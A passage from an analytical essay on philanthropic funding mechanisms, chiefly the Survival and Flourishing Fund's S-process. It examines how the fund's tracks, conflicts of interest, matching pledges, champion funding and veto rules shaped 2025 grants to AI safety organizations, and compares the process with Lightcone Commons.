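| Lightcone Infrastructure (runs Lightcone Commons) | 1,245 | 26 | 0 | 40 |
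| FAR AI (technical safety research) | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (policy research) | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 |
| Tarbell Center (AI journalism) | 286 | 47 | 48 | 402 |

FAR AI received $676,000 from the simulated average but only $243,000 from the three tracks together, while MIRI depended almost entirely on the Freedom Track. We would expect this if many recommenders thought fairly well of FAR AI but few ranked it first, while a few strongly favoured MIRI. Suppose three recommenders each have a different favourite. Each values the first dollar to their own favourite at 10 and to the others' favourites at zero, and all three value the first dollar to a fourth organization at 6. A simulated average would fund the fourth organization first, because its mean value is 6 and each favourite's is 3.3. Recommenders allocating money separately would not fund it until their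 own favourites had received enough that another dollar was worth less than 6.

But these amounts are not ratings, and the same pattern could have arisen because the money was allocated in turns. FAR AI may have received little from the three tracks because it had already received money from the simulated average, and MIRI may have received nothing from the average because it had already received money from the Freedom Track. A zero can also mean that the money ran out, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond the amount that Tallinn funded.

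Conflicts of interest probably lowered MIRI's figure from the Main Track, since its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Soares, both sat on that track. If the usual rule applied, neither could fund MIRI. If the simulated average also counted their missing curves as zeros, it would have understated MIRI's value by a sixth. A conflict may also explain the Freedom Track's small grant to Lightcone Infrastructure, since Mowshowitz sat on that track and had been barred from funding Lightcone in 2021.

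Matching pledges also affected the amounts. Applicants could ask for money that they would receive only if they also raised money from other donors, and the algorithm raised their evaluations to reflect the outside money. FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI both chose a rate of 25 cents from Tallinn for each outside dollar, and most of the money recommended for them was matching money. Their success with the simulated average may therefore reflect the terms they offered as well as broad approval.

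The Freedom Track also cannot be assumed to represent people concerned about freedom. It had three members, and two of them, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, had held the same role in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The large grant to MIRI could reflect a worldview the members shared or one member's personal opinion. The recommenders' individual curves would help show which, and each recommender is free to publish their own.

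For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and $2–4 million. It planned to announce the main recommendations in September and the others by the end of November. Lightcone Commons, which has no special tracks, has decided the grants in its first round. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, had expected that round to distribute $15–25 million. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000. This gives evaluators a reason to work hard, but also to recommend what funders already like.

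### Champion funding

The S-process uses champion funding, which requires a project to have strong support from at least one evaluator, whatever the others think. The fund says that it generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that its grants don't represent the group's average opinion. In the earlier example of the 5 and the 0, the project could get a grant under champion funding but would be rejected under the Long-Term Future Fund's average score.

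When camps disagree, the rule lets each fund the work it considers best. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, which compares the process with an ordinary foundation, agrees that funding the best things according to several perspectives is generally good. An ideal foundation could do this too, but the essay accepts that bureaucracies tend to become cautious and settle on one viewpoint. Replying to its criticisms, Habryka argued that foundation staff share a reputation and so present a united front to the donor, while S-process evaluators with different worldviews criticize each other's recommendations.

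The main objection is that the most enthusiastic evaluator is often the one who has made the largest error. Suppose a project's true value is 5, and evaluators' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of six ratings will average about 7.5, and the highest of twelve about 8.3. The top score becomes more inflated as evaluators are added, even though the average becomes more accurate.

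Champion funding therefore favours projects that are hard to judge. With twelve evaluators, a project with a true value of 4 and scores with a standard deviation of 3 would get a top score of about 8.9, while a better project, with a value of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, would get only 7.6. The S-process limits the effect of such errors because a recommender who overrates one project has less money for other favourites, but the error still affects how that recommender's money is spent.

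This objection applies to noise more than to worldviews. If a pessimist about prosaic methods rates Q highly and would again next month, the score reflects a lasting opinion, although it may still be wrong. A funder can reduce the noise by asking several members of a camp to rate that camp's favourites. In the divided panel, lasting opinion would account for 92% of the variance in the average score from three members of one camp, compared with 80% for one member's score. The funder could then support what each camp values on reflection instead of what one member happened to overrate.

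### Harmful projects and vetoes

A mistake is more serious when the project could do harm. If any one of several people can make something happen alone, a harmful action becomes more likely as the group grows, even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, if six evaluators each independently have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 47%. With twelve evaluators, it is 72%.

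Mowshowitz generally thinks that society restrains people too much, but he thinks the S-process goes to the opposite extreme. The algorithm mostly treats a terrible rating like a mediocre one, because neither stops another recommender from funding the project. In 2021, several recommenders wanted to fund organizations that others considered harmful. The objectors had to rely on persuasion, and many of those organizations ended up with nothing.

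Averaging offers only partial protection. In 2025, two or more recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but the company still received $108,000 from the simulated average and $559,000 from the Main Track. A project can have a good average even if a minority considers it dangerous, especially if the scale has no negative values.

A veto would stop more harmful projects, but it would also block many harmless ones. If each of twelve evaluators has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a harmless project dangerous, a rule that lets any one of them veto the project will reject it 72% of the time. Requiring three objections lowers that figure to 11% and would still stop almost every harmful project in the earlier example.

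Those figures assume independent errors, so they don't apply to camps. Three pessimists might object to P because better training methods make AI products more useful and speed up development. Three optimists might object to a treaty campaign because they expect it to discredit AI safety. If either camp can block the other's favourites, the funder can support only R and other projects that neither camp opposes. Requiring objections from both camps before blocking a project would avoid this, but it would also allow a project that only one camp can recognize as dangerous.

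Evaluators may not want a veto. In the 2021 round, any one recommender could originally keep a grant off the public list by objecting, although the organization would still receive the money. Mowshowitz says the recommenders unanimously gave up this power because not using it would have looked like an endorsement. He suggested letting people enter negative values that everyone could see, but every formula he considered for including them in the allocation gave evaluators an incentive to exaggerate the harm of a rival's favourite.

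Mowshowitz also suggested that the group first fund organizations that most recommenders would support if each controlled all the money. This would secure money for shared second choices such as R, so recommenders would no longer have an incentive to leave them for someone else to fund. It would not prevent harmful projects with a single champion from being funded. Lightcone Commons accepts that risk and gives evaluators no way to block a grant. As a safeguard, evaluators can post criticism for funders to read before they commit their money.
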